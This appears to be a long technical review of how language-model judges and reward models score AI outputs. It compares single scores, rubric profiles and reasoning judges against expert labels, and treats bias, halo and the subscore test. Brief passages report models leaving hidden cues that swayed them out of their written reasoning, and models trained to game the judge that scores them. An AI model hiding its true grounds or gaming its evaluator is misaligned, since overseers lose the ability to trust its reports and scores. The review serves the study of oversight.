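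Newer models are not always better judges. The *OSReward* benchmark (2026) ranks 27 judges by how accurately they evaluate agents that operate computers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rank highest and GPT-4o is far down the list, as expected if newer models judge better. But GPT-5 ranks above the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Trained reward models don't improve in this way until someone retrains them on a new base model. They also take on that model's faults, including its value biases (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). A judge that applies a rubric also improves with its underlying model, as Mu and colleagues' yes-or-no grader did. The single score's only advantage here is that nobody has to write and revise criteria, and language models can now do much of that work.

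### How current single-score judges work

The classifier type, the Bradley–Terry reward model, scores each answer separately, so their order hardly matters. Nandakishore found that swapping the answers changed the decision of Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open classifier, on 0.2% of items, compared with 21.9% for Qwen3-8B prompted to choose between answers.

A prompted judge can instead rate one answer at a time, but the ratings are coarse. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judge models to rate the same answers ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. Llama 70B, rating from 1 to 5, scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were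 ties.

Their remedy uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating before it writes one:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,p(i)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the probability of rating $i$. A judge that is 60% likely to write 8 and 40% likely to write 9 gives a weighted score of 8.4, and one that is 80% likely to write 8 and 20% likely to write 9 gives 8.2. Both would usually have written 8. Weighted scores matched or improved average accuracy for most of the judges, with gains of up to 5 points.

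Reasoning judges write out an analysis before the verdict. Liu and colleagues first trained a small judge to imitate the reasoning and scores of gpt-oss-120b. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$, where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score from 0 to 9 and $s$ is the larger model's. A score that is off by 3 receives 0.89, while an invalid one receives −1. This second stage mainly taught the judge to finish in the right format. Agreement rose with the amount of reasoning, from 79.9 for an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens (word fragments) per verdict to 86.0 for one that wrote 200 and 89.3 for one that wrote 982. At that length, a verdict can take as much computation as the answer it judges.

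*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs using the same 4-billion-parameter base model and data. It also introduces a hybrid, LatentRM, in which one copy of the model writes an analysis and a second copy reads it and returns a number. Training rewards the first copy for analyses that make the number more accurate. The first column below shows rank correlation with the correct order on familiar kinds of data, and the others show accuracy on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

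| Judge | Familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Reasoning, written score | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The classifier fitted familiar data better than the reasoning judge, but lost that advantage on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content regardless of style. Each design was trained only once, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

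### Standing on benchmarks

*Skill-RM* (2026), published in June, compares several kinds of judge. The table combines this comparison with Lail and Markham's April results and Nandakishore's October results.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Classifier | 87.6 | 92.3 | Nandakishore |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 84.1 | 92.8 | *Skill-RM* |
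| GPT-5.4, eight scores | Prompted | 81.5 | – | Lail and Markham |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 78.2 | 82.6 | *Skill-RM* |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 73.2 | 72.6 | Nandakishore |
| GPT-5.4, one score | Prompted | 71.7 | – | Lail and Markham |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning | 71.0 | 83.9 | *Skill-RM* |
| Rubric-RM, 8B, five votes | Rubric | 67.3 | 80.6 | *Skill-RM* |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 64.9 | 73.1 | *Skill-RM* |

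On these numbers, a small trained classifier outscores much larger prompted models, as well as the reasoning and rubric judges. The lead deserves some caution, partly because Nandakishore chose the Skywork model for topping the RewardBench 2 leaderboard among models of its size. Nandakishore also leaves out the subset with several equally good answers, as do Lail and Markham, so scores from different sources may not be comparable. Classifiers can also benefit from training data that resembles the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork had to remove 4,957 pairs from the data for an earlier model because they overlapped with prompts in the first RewardBench.

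The totals also obscure low accuracy on the RewardBench 2 tasks that test precise instructions, such as formatting rules. GPT-5.4 with one score was right 34.0% of the time on these tasks, where guessing gives 25%. Liu and Wang report 36.9% for a version of RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters, compared with 79.2% on staying on topic. Precise instructions are easy to write down, and a program can often check exactly whether a response follows them.

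More specialised benchmarks followed in 2026, including OSReward for computer use and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports. All of these benchmarks test judges on fixed sets of outputs, so a judge that is accurate on them may still overrate the outputs of a model trained to get high scores from it.

### Recovering the grounds of a score

The standard objection to a single score is that nobody can see what it depends on. Some researchers try to find out from the preference data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of choices into written principles and tests those principles by having an AI annotator apply them. Movva and colleagues start from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair of answers, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network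 describes each difference using only a few features. They use 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. One language model names each feature, and another checks the names against new pairs.

They then predicted people's choices from the readable features alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 across seven datasets and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

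Both sides can cite this result. If the features had predicted everything, the reward model would have contained nothing hidden, but also no tacit knowledge. The missing third might be expertise that nobody can put into words, or it might be bias, but some of it is neither. The embeddings themselves predict less well than the reward model, and the features recover 84% of what the embeddings can predict, so much of the shortfall is already present in the embeddings before any features are named.

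The features also exposed preferences that many developers would reject. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points after controlling for length. A developer who learns this before training can correct the data.

Explaining people's choices does not explain a particular reward model. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a language model to state which behaviours a given reward model was rewarding. They tested each stated behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. Across three reward models, the explanations predicted which answer the reward model preferred in 82% to 92% of cases, but only 38% to 48% of the stated behaviours passed both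 tests. Clumsy editing may account for some failures, but an overseer who relied on the high prediction rate would still often be wrong about what would change the score.

Other methods look inside the scorer. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in an existing reward model and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the model's training data. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) both found that a judge's internal states can hold more information about quality than its score does.

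The objection also applies in part to profiles, because a language model's grounds for returning "tone: 2 out of 5" are hidden. But readers of a profile at least know what each number is meant to measure, which readers of a single score have to infer.

### Whether a judge's written reasons are its real ones

Reasoning judges may not offer an easier solution, because their analysis, though anyone can read it, may omit what influenced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer and left them out of their written reasoning. Even recent reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions, but Zheng and colleagues' judge shows the same problem in judging, since it praised whichever answer the order of presentation favoured.

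Training can remove one cause, which is that a model shown the correct verdict before it writes its reasons learns to justify a conclusion it was given. To avoid this, Liu and Wang had their teacher model judge each answer without seeing the preferred label or the rival answer. They used the labels only to discard the 27% of cases in which the result was invalid or the teacher's scores failed to favour the preferred answer. The teacher wrote the remaining texts while reaching its own verdict, though the reasons in them could still be incomplete.

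In the hybrid design, the written analysis and the score can disagree. Lee and colleagues found that when LatentRM's written ratings ranked the worse answer first, its final score often ranked the better one first. This makes LatentRM a more accurate judge, but a person who read only the analysis would reach the wrong verdict in those cases. To find out whether the length or order of the answers influenced a judge, an overseer has to change it and run the judge again.

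## Which approach agrees better with expert judgement

Which approach agrees better with experts depends on what the experts reward in their labels, who wrote the criteria, and whether the judge grades answers one at a time or compares them. Many studies change several of these factors at once, so the most informative comparisons keep the judge model and its inputs fixed.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

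Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Each judge model worked under four sets of instructions with a similar level of detail:

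- Holistic: assess the candidate as a whole against a short rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style.
- Candidate split: break the candidate into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Reference split: break the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Both splits together.

The questions came from three public datasets, with 200 questions and 400 candidate answers from each. The fully supported candidate was always a copy of the reference. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions that call for lists. In both, the other candidate contained only the first half of the correct answers. In TruthfulQA, it was usually a common misconception. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the datasets.

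| Instructions | ASQA, Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 |
| Candidate split | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| Reference split | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Both splits | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 |

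On ASQA, the holistic rubric beat the candidate split by 7.25 to 15.5 points when a fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, is included. The reference split beat the holistic rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points.

These gaps follow from what each procedure can detect. A list of the candidate's claims contains only what the candidate includes, so if an answer gives half of the correct facts, every claim on the list passes. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half-answers as partial when the candidate answer was split into claims, but 87% when the reference answer was split instead. Splitting the reference in effect produces a rubric for that question, so each omission appears as an unmet criterion. TruthfulQA tests for contradictions, and checking the candidate's claims one by one is a good way to find those. On that benchmark, splitting the candidate answer was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for all four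 judges, and significantly more accurate for two.

Splitting also usually takes more tokens. On ASQA, the reference split used 28–29% more than the holistic rubric. On QAMPARI, it used 63–69% more and gained almost no accuracy, because the holistic judges were already right more than 99% of the time.

Zhang tested whether the holistic prompt did better because it mentioned completeness and the candidate-split prompt didn't. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 scored 78% with a candidate-split prompt that asked for completeness, still below the 88–94% it scored with three versions of the holistic prompt.

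A more serious limitation is that no expert supplied the labels. The reference split applies almost the same test that defined a partial answer in ASQA, so its high accuracy shows that it enforces completeness strictly. When Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand, nine labels differed from the constructed ones. All nine were ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered fully supported. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage. Under Zhang's looser labels, the order reversed for every judge. The candidate split got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the holistic rubric 52 or 53, and the reference split 50 to 52. Gaps of one or two answers from a single annotator can't show which design experts would generally agree with, but the ranking does depend on whether an incomplete answer counts as a fault.

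### Essays and instruction following

People have scored school essays both overall and trait by trait for decades, which makes essays a natural test. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used three essay tasks to compare overall scores from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B with human overall scores, and the models' scores for traits such as organization or word choice with human trait scores. The study also used 50 instructions with five answers each. Experts had rated these answers overall from 1 to 5 and with yes-or-no questions.

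Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two raters put every pair of essays in the same order, about 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. The table gives GPT-4o's results, and for essays it shows the range across traits.

| Material | One overall score | All traits or questions in one call | One call for each | One call for each, plus examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
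| Essay task 1 | 0.437 | 0.388–0.464 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.472–0.554 |
| Essay task 4 | 0.695 | 0.595–0.696 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.639–0.698 |
| Essay task 6 | 0.629 | 0.510–0.652 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.546–0.676 |
| Instruction following | 0.536 | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |

Trait scores mostly agreed better with human raters than overall scores did on task 1, but mostly worse on tasks 4 and 6. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the overall rubric for task 1 requires a rater to weigh many connected requirements, so splitting it helps, while the other two rubrics are simple enough to apply whole. However, Llama's overall score on task 1 agreed better with human raters (0.576) than any of its trait scores did, despite using the same complex rubric. The human overall and trait scores also came from different raters with different instructions. For example, spelling and punctuation were scored as a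 trait, but raters giving the overall score were instructed to ignore them.

Comparing trait scores with overall scores requires a rule for deciding which essay has the better set of traits. For essays, the team used Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it scores at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. An essay with trait scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 doesn't beat one with four 3s, though most teachers would probably prefer the first. The rule avoids choosing weights for the traits, but a disagreement on a single trait can remove a pair from the comparison, so the team treats the result as a lower bound on agreement. By this measure, human overall and trait scores agreed at 0.59 to 0.68. The rule doesn't affect the essay results in the table, which compare overall scores with overall scores and traits with traits.

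On instruction following, the checklist agreed less well with expert judgement than the overall rating did. The team points out that counting the share of "yes" answers gives every question the same weight, while an expert's overall rating may not. Some of the gap may also come from how τ is calculated. When a judge gives graded scores and people give yes-or-no labels, τ can't exceed about 0.71 even if the judge's order is perfect.

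GPT-4o did much worse when it answered all the questions in one call, with agreement of 0.167, compared with 0.464 when each question had its own call. Arithmetic doesn't explain this drop. In the single call, its answers leaned heavily towards "yes". More recent judges may be less sensitive to this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on nine human-labelled sets. The judges marked either one criterion per call or the whole rubric in one call, giving a verdict for each criterion in both cases. The choice did not change the study's main conclusions about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers, but this does not show that the two modes are equally accurate.

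*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors lower the value more than small ones. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on overall scores, 0.41 on a set with three traits and 0.32 on a set with six. The gap may not be due to the type of scoring, because each figure comes from different essays. The overall scores were for US pupils' persuasive essays and the trait scores were for English learners' writing, so the writers, raters and scales all differed.

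Comparing prompts within each set gives better evidence. Giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric text instead of a short prompt raised its agreement on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60. On traits, the full text lowered agreement from 0.32 to 0.24 on the six-trait set and from 0.41 to 0.39 on the three-trait set. For the other four models, the full text also raised agreement on overall scores and lowered it on the three-trait set, but it lowered agreement on the six-trait set for only one.

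Part of the low agreement on traits comes from harsh scoring, which is easy to correct. With its best prompt, the same model scored the six-trait essays 0.66 points too low on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. It was harshest on traits such as grammar and conventions. A constant offset lowers kappa even when the model ranks the essays correctly. Kucia and colleagues propose estimating the offset from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. Newer models also tend to score harshly. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, all three of Rao and Callison-Burch's language-model judges scored lower on average than the human raters.

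### Lawyers comparing legal work

The largest advantage for overall judgement comes from law. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience for *JudgmentBench*. The 30 tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or outlining a reply brief, came from the legal AI company Harvey, each with a rubric written by legal experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs, never both.

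| Result | Pairwise preference | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling attorneys | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations make individual attorneys seem more accurate than they were. Each pair of quality levels on each task received about 17 judgements. If each judgement were independently right 67% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore produces a nearly perfect order from judgements that are individually only modestly better than chance. The second row is more relevant to an overseer who can get only one judgement per output.

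The rubrics did poorly largely because their criteria rarely distinguished between the answers. In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the two answers received the same points. When the points differed, the answer from the higher level got more only slightly more than half the time.

The result depends heavily on how the team constructed quality. The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so an attorney who simply preferred longer answers would have scored almost perfectly. To test this, the team regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, then asked attorneys to judge the pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The team modelled the two rates as

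$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length, and $Q$ is the rest. Solving the equations gives $L = 13.3$ points and $Q = 7.0$, so about 66% of the original advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% that rubric scores achieved on the full set. Yang and colleagues caution that the length effect may not be pure bias, because good legal work often covers more, and the regenerated answers may have gained substance as well as length.

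The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, so a general impression was enough to recover the order. A real memo may be deep but imprecise, and a rubric is more likely to be useful there. The team tried mixed levels of quality with language-model judges, and comparison again did better, but the team did not repeat the test with attorneys.

The study also can't separate the effect of judging answers overall from the effect of comparing them. The rubric scores were itemised and each applied to one answer, while the preferences were overall verdicts on two answers side by side. People generally find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either, so comparison alone might account for the result. Testing this would require attorneys to grade single answers overall, or to compare pairs with the rubric in view.

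*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of legal grading, describes how GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four US law exams. With a bare prompt, its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80. With the professor's rubric, the correlations rose to between 0.78 and 0.93. Scoring each part of the rubric separately did not improve agreement further, and neither did comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric, so the improvement on these exams came from the written criteria. Nagl argues that real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and that a rubric records these differences, which were largely missing from the three constructed levels in JudgmentBench.

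### When written criteria make a judge worse

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B write criteria and then judge with them. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, and about 10,000 human preferences from the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent.

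| How the model wrote its criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| From the task alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| After seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Recursive method | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the task alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points, and on JudgeBench both judges did worse than guessing. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise. For example, "explains each step clearly" does not favour a correct proof over an equally clear wrong one. Ties may also have lowered accuracy, because an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, and a tie may count as wrong.

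Their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts with criteria that a model writes after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the method splits it into narrower ones, because a requirement that most answers meet does little to identify the best one. It discards criteria that repeat others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

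The final step sets the weights so that overlapping criteria do not dominate. The team shows that the highest possible error rate falls as this ratio rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion's verdict tends to favour the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes the size of the criteria's errors and how strongly they are correlated. If 20 equally useful criteria have equal weights and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, their ratio is about 1.9 times that of a single criterion, so together they do slightly less well than two independent ones. Correcting the weights for overlap raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

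Much of the method's gain may come from the better information in its sample answers, half of which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than the GPT-4o judge. Accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o supplied all the samples and 72.4% when Gemini did. On questions with a correct answer, a stronger model's attempts can act as a rough answer key. The experiment lacks a control in which the judge sees the same samples but writes no criteria.

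On long documents, a rubric also sometimes improves a judge's agreement with experts and sometimes reduces it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested the same judges on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens, with and without a rubric written for the type of task. Each cell below shows accuracy in percent without the rubric, then with it.

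| Expert judgement of | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research reports | 55.0 → 71.3 | 47.3 → 71.0 | 59.3 → 72.0 | 59.7 → 70.7 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 70.7 → 80.1 | 41.9 → 71.5 | 70.7 → 63.4 | 69.1 → 72.8 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 72.4 → 63.8 | 32.9 → 20.3 | 78.5 → 60.6 | 75.2 → 65.5 |
| Insight in systematic reviews | 53.9 → 52.8 | 41.1 → 38.9 | 46.1 → 39.4 | 50.6 → 47.8 |
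| Creative writing | 58.8 → 58.6 | 52.7 → 57.2 | 58.4 → 58.4 | 59.1 → 57.8 |

Rubrics improved agreement with experts on research reports and usually on the structure of surveys. They reduced it for all four judges on survey content and on insight, and made little difference on creative writing except for GPT-5.2. Structure may differ from content and insight because experts judge it by features a rubric can name, while judging the other two requires knowledge of the field that general criteria do not supply. The comparison tests only whether written criteria help, so it does not show whether several scores work better than one.

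A language-model judge can disagree with examiners even when it has their criteria. Nagl describes a Polish study in which such a judge received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

### Criteria from experts and criteria from models

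Writing criteria by hand is slow. According to Nagl, each task in a Chinese legal benchmark took experts about three hours, including its rubric. Model-written rubrics are much cheaper, but they fell short of expert ones in the comparisons Nagl reviews, where the models had no reference solution to work from. Agreement with human graders also dropped when models elaborated on human rubrics. When researchers revised essay rubrics using answers that people had already scored, the revised rubrics did as well as detailed human-written ones.

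That pattern fits Shen and colleagues' results on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o both wrote the criteria and applied them. The criteria made its judgements worse when it wrote them knowing only the task, and better when it had seen good answers first. Writing criteria does not help a model that does not know what separates a good answer from a bad one.

Having experts write the rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either, since experts wrote the rubrics that did so poorly in JudgmentBench. A rubric that helps one judge also may not help another. In a study of German law exams that Nagl cites, GPT-5 agreed more with human graders when it was given a sample solution, more still when it was given the grading scheme instead, and most when it was given both. The same additions made GPT-5.1 agree with the graders less.

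### Which people set the standard

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the scores of one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with human scores for 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Across these four dimensions, the judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

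One crowdworker's ratings correlated 0.62 with the average of the other four, so careless answers probably don't explain the crowd's low correlation with the judge. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

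The experts' scores varied with which of 16 systems had written the summary, while the crowd's scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system. A developer choosing between systems would therefore learn almost nothing from the crowd's ratings, however consistent they were. Narayanan could not identify the cause of this difference between the groups. The experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, so the procedure differed as well as the people. The evidence also comes from a single dataset.

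The groups disagreed on all four dimensions, so naming the dimensions did not resolve their disagreement. A profile and a single score can therefore look equally good or equally useless, depending on whose labels a study uses.

Experts also disagree. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a marking guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, so a language-model judge can match the average better than most professors would. Averages also hide reasonable dissent. In a study of Thai bar exams, three examiners split over a point that the grading rules left open. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 sided with the majority or came close to it, and none arrived at the dissenter's view, which was also defensible.

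Agreement between model judges does not show that they agree with people. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On a set of assistant replies, for example, average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. When a second model gives the same score as the first, both may be making the same mistake.

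### Conditions that favour each approach

Scores on separate criteria agree better with expert judgement when the experts are checking for known content and the criteria come from a reference answer or a professional marking scheme. An overall verdict agrees better when the aim is to rank answers by general quality, or when the only available criteria are generic and were written without seeing any answers. Checking an answer claim by claim works for finding false statements, but not for finding omissions.

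The US law exam results suggest that overseers who need only a grade could show the judge task-specific criteria and ask for one overall score, which is cheaper than asking for separate marks. Separate marks would still help explain the grade. Before choosing, an overseer could have several experts label a few dozen outputs, including some that are correct but incomplete. In Zhang's sample, different labels on nine such answers were enough to reverse the ranking of the three designs.

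## Whether the separate scores measure separate things

A profile can show what is wrong with an answer only if its dimensions carry different information. If a judge gives a transcript five scores that all reflect one overall impression, the overseer has only one measurement.

A rater's general impression can influence scores that should be independent, an effect psychologists call halo. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on halo in human raters from as early as 1920, and mention halo as a reason to have judges mark one criterion at a time.

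Correlation between dimensions does not prove halo. Strengths tend to occur together, since a careful writer usually gets both the facts and the grammar right. Criteria can also overlap in meaning, which is why even a perfect judge would have marked transcript B down on two criteria for the agent's single lie. A test for halo therefore has to separate the correlation the judge adds from the correlation already present in the work.

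### The subscore test

Exam boards face a similar question when they decide whether to report a mathematics mark beside a total. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines that lead to a simple rule: report a subscore only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does. The rule uses these quantities:

- The observed subscore $s$ is the mark on one part of the test, and the observed total $x$ is the mark on the whole.
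- The true subscore $s_t$ and true total $x_t$ are the marks a person would average over many equivalent tests.
- Reliability, $r_s$ for the subscore and $r_x$ for the total, is the correlation between marks on two equivalent tests.
- The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures how well something predicts the true subscore. It is 0 for a predictor no better than giving everyone the average, and 1 for a perfect one.

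Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the two values to compare:

$$\text{PRMSE}_s = r_s, \qquad \text{PRMSE}_x = \rho^2(s_t, x_t)\; r_x$$

Here $\rho(s_t, x_t)$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70, its true correlation with the total is 0.95, and the total has a reliability of 0.92. The total's value is then 0.95² × 0.92 = 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the subscore. The total predicts the true subscore better than the subscore itself does, so the subscore adds nothing. This can happen because the total draws on more questions and so contains less noise.

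If the true correlation were 0.80 instead, the total would score only 0.80² × 0.92 = 0.59, and the subscore would pass. With these reliabilities, the subscore passes when the true correlation is below about 0.87.

Sinharay and colleagues applied the test to a US exam for prospective primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each subject.

| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | Adds value? |
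|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

A subscore that fails on its own may still be useful in combination with the total. A weighted average of the two raised the values to between 0.79 and 0.87, better than either alone in every subject. For a candidate with 12 out of 30 in mathematics but a nearly average total, the estimated true mathematics mark is 13.1 from the mathematics mark alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the combination.

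Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests in which 16 had no subscore that added value. Simulations suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. The true correlation can be high even when the observed one is low, because noise lowers the observed correlation. For example, if two subscores correlate at 0.45 and each has a reliability of 0.50, their estimated true correlation is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90.

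The team also showed how subscores based on few questions mislead. They divided the mathematics and science questions into three equivalent forms, each with 10 questions per subject. On the first form, 373 people looked strong in science and weak in mathematics. On the other two forms, only 49% and 50% of them scored higher in science than in mathematics.

To apply the test to a judge, an overseer has to decide what counts as an equivalent test. Asking the same judge to score the same answer again is a poor choice, because a judge that repeats its mistakes will appear reliable and almost any dimension will pass. If the profile is meant to describe a model, a fresh set of prompts on the same dimension is better, preferably scored by a different judge.

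The test also works better for common faults than for rare ones. If only one transcript in a thousand contains deception, the deception score hardly varies, and a little noise can make its reliability very low. The score may then fail the test, even though that one transcript is what the overseer is looking for.

### Halo in essay judges

The most detailed measurement of halo in language-model judges comes from Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, who registered the analysis plan before collecting data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times, on five competencies. Sunkavalli computed residual halo, the part that remains after allowing for the quality of the essays, in three steps:

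1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. A positive remainder, or residual, means that the judge was more generous than expected.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of competencies and average the ten correlations.

The average is positive if a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than expected also tends to score its argument higher than expected. The mean across the 12 judges was .264. The ordinary correlations between the judges' scores were much higher, from .48 to .79, mostly because strong essays really are strong in several ways.

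Residual halo ranged widely across judges, from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. An overseer therefore can't assume that a profile from one judge is as informative as the same profile from another.

When 11 of Sunkavalli's judges scored the same English essays as trained people, on the same traits, the judges showed less halo than the people did. Sunkavalli's earlier, planned comparison had suggested that judges showed more halo than the people, whose pooled figure was .148. But in that comparison the people had scored different essays from the judges, in English, and on different traits.

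| English essays | Residual halo of judges | Residual halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07–.36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27–.58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still regards the question as unresolved, because the statistic depends heavily on which other raters are included in the calculation. The same human raters had scored .00 to .26 when the model was fitted to people alone.

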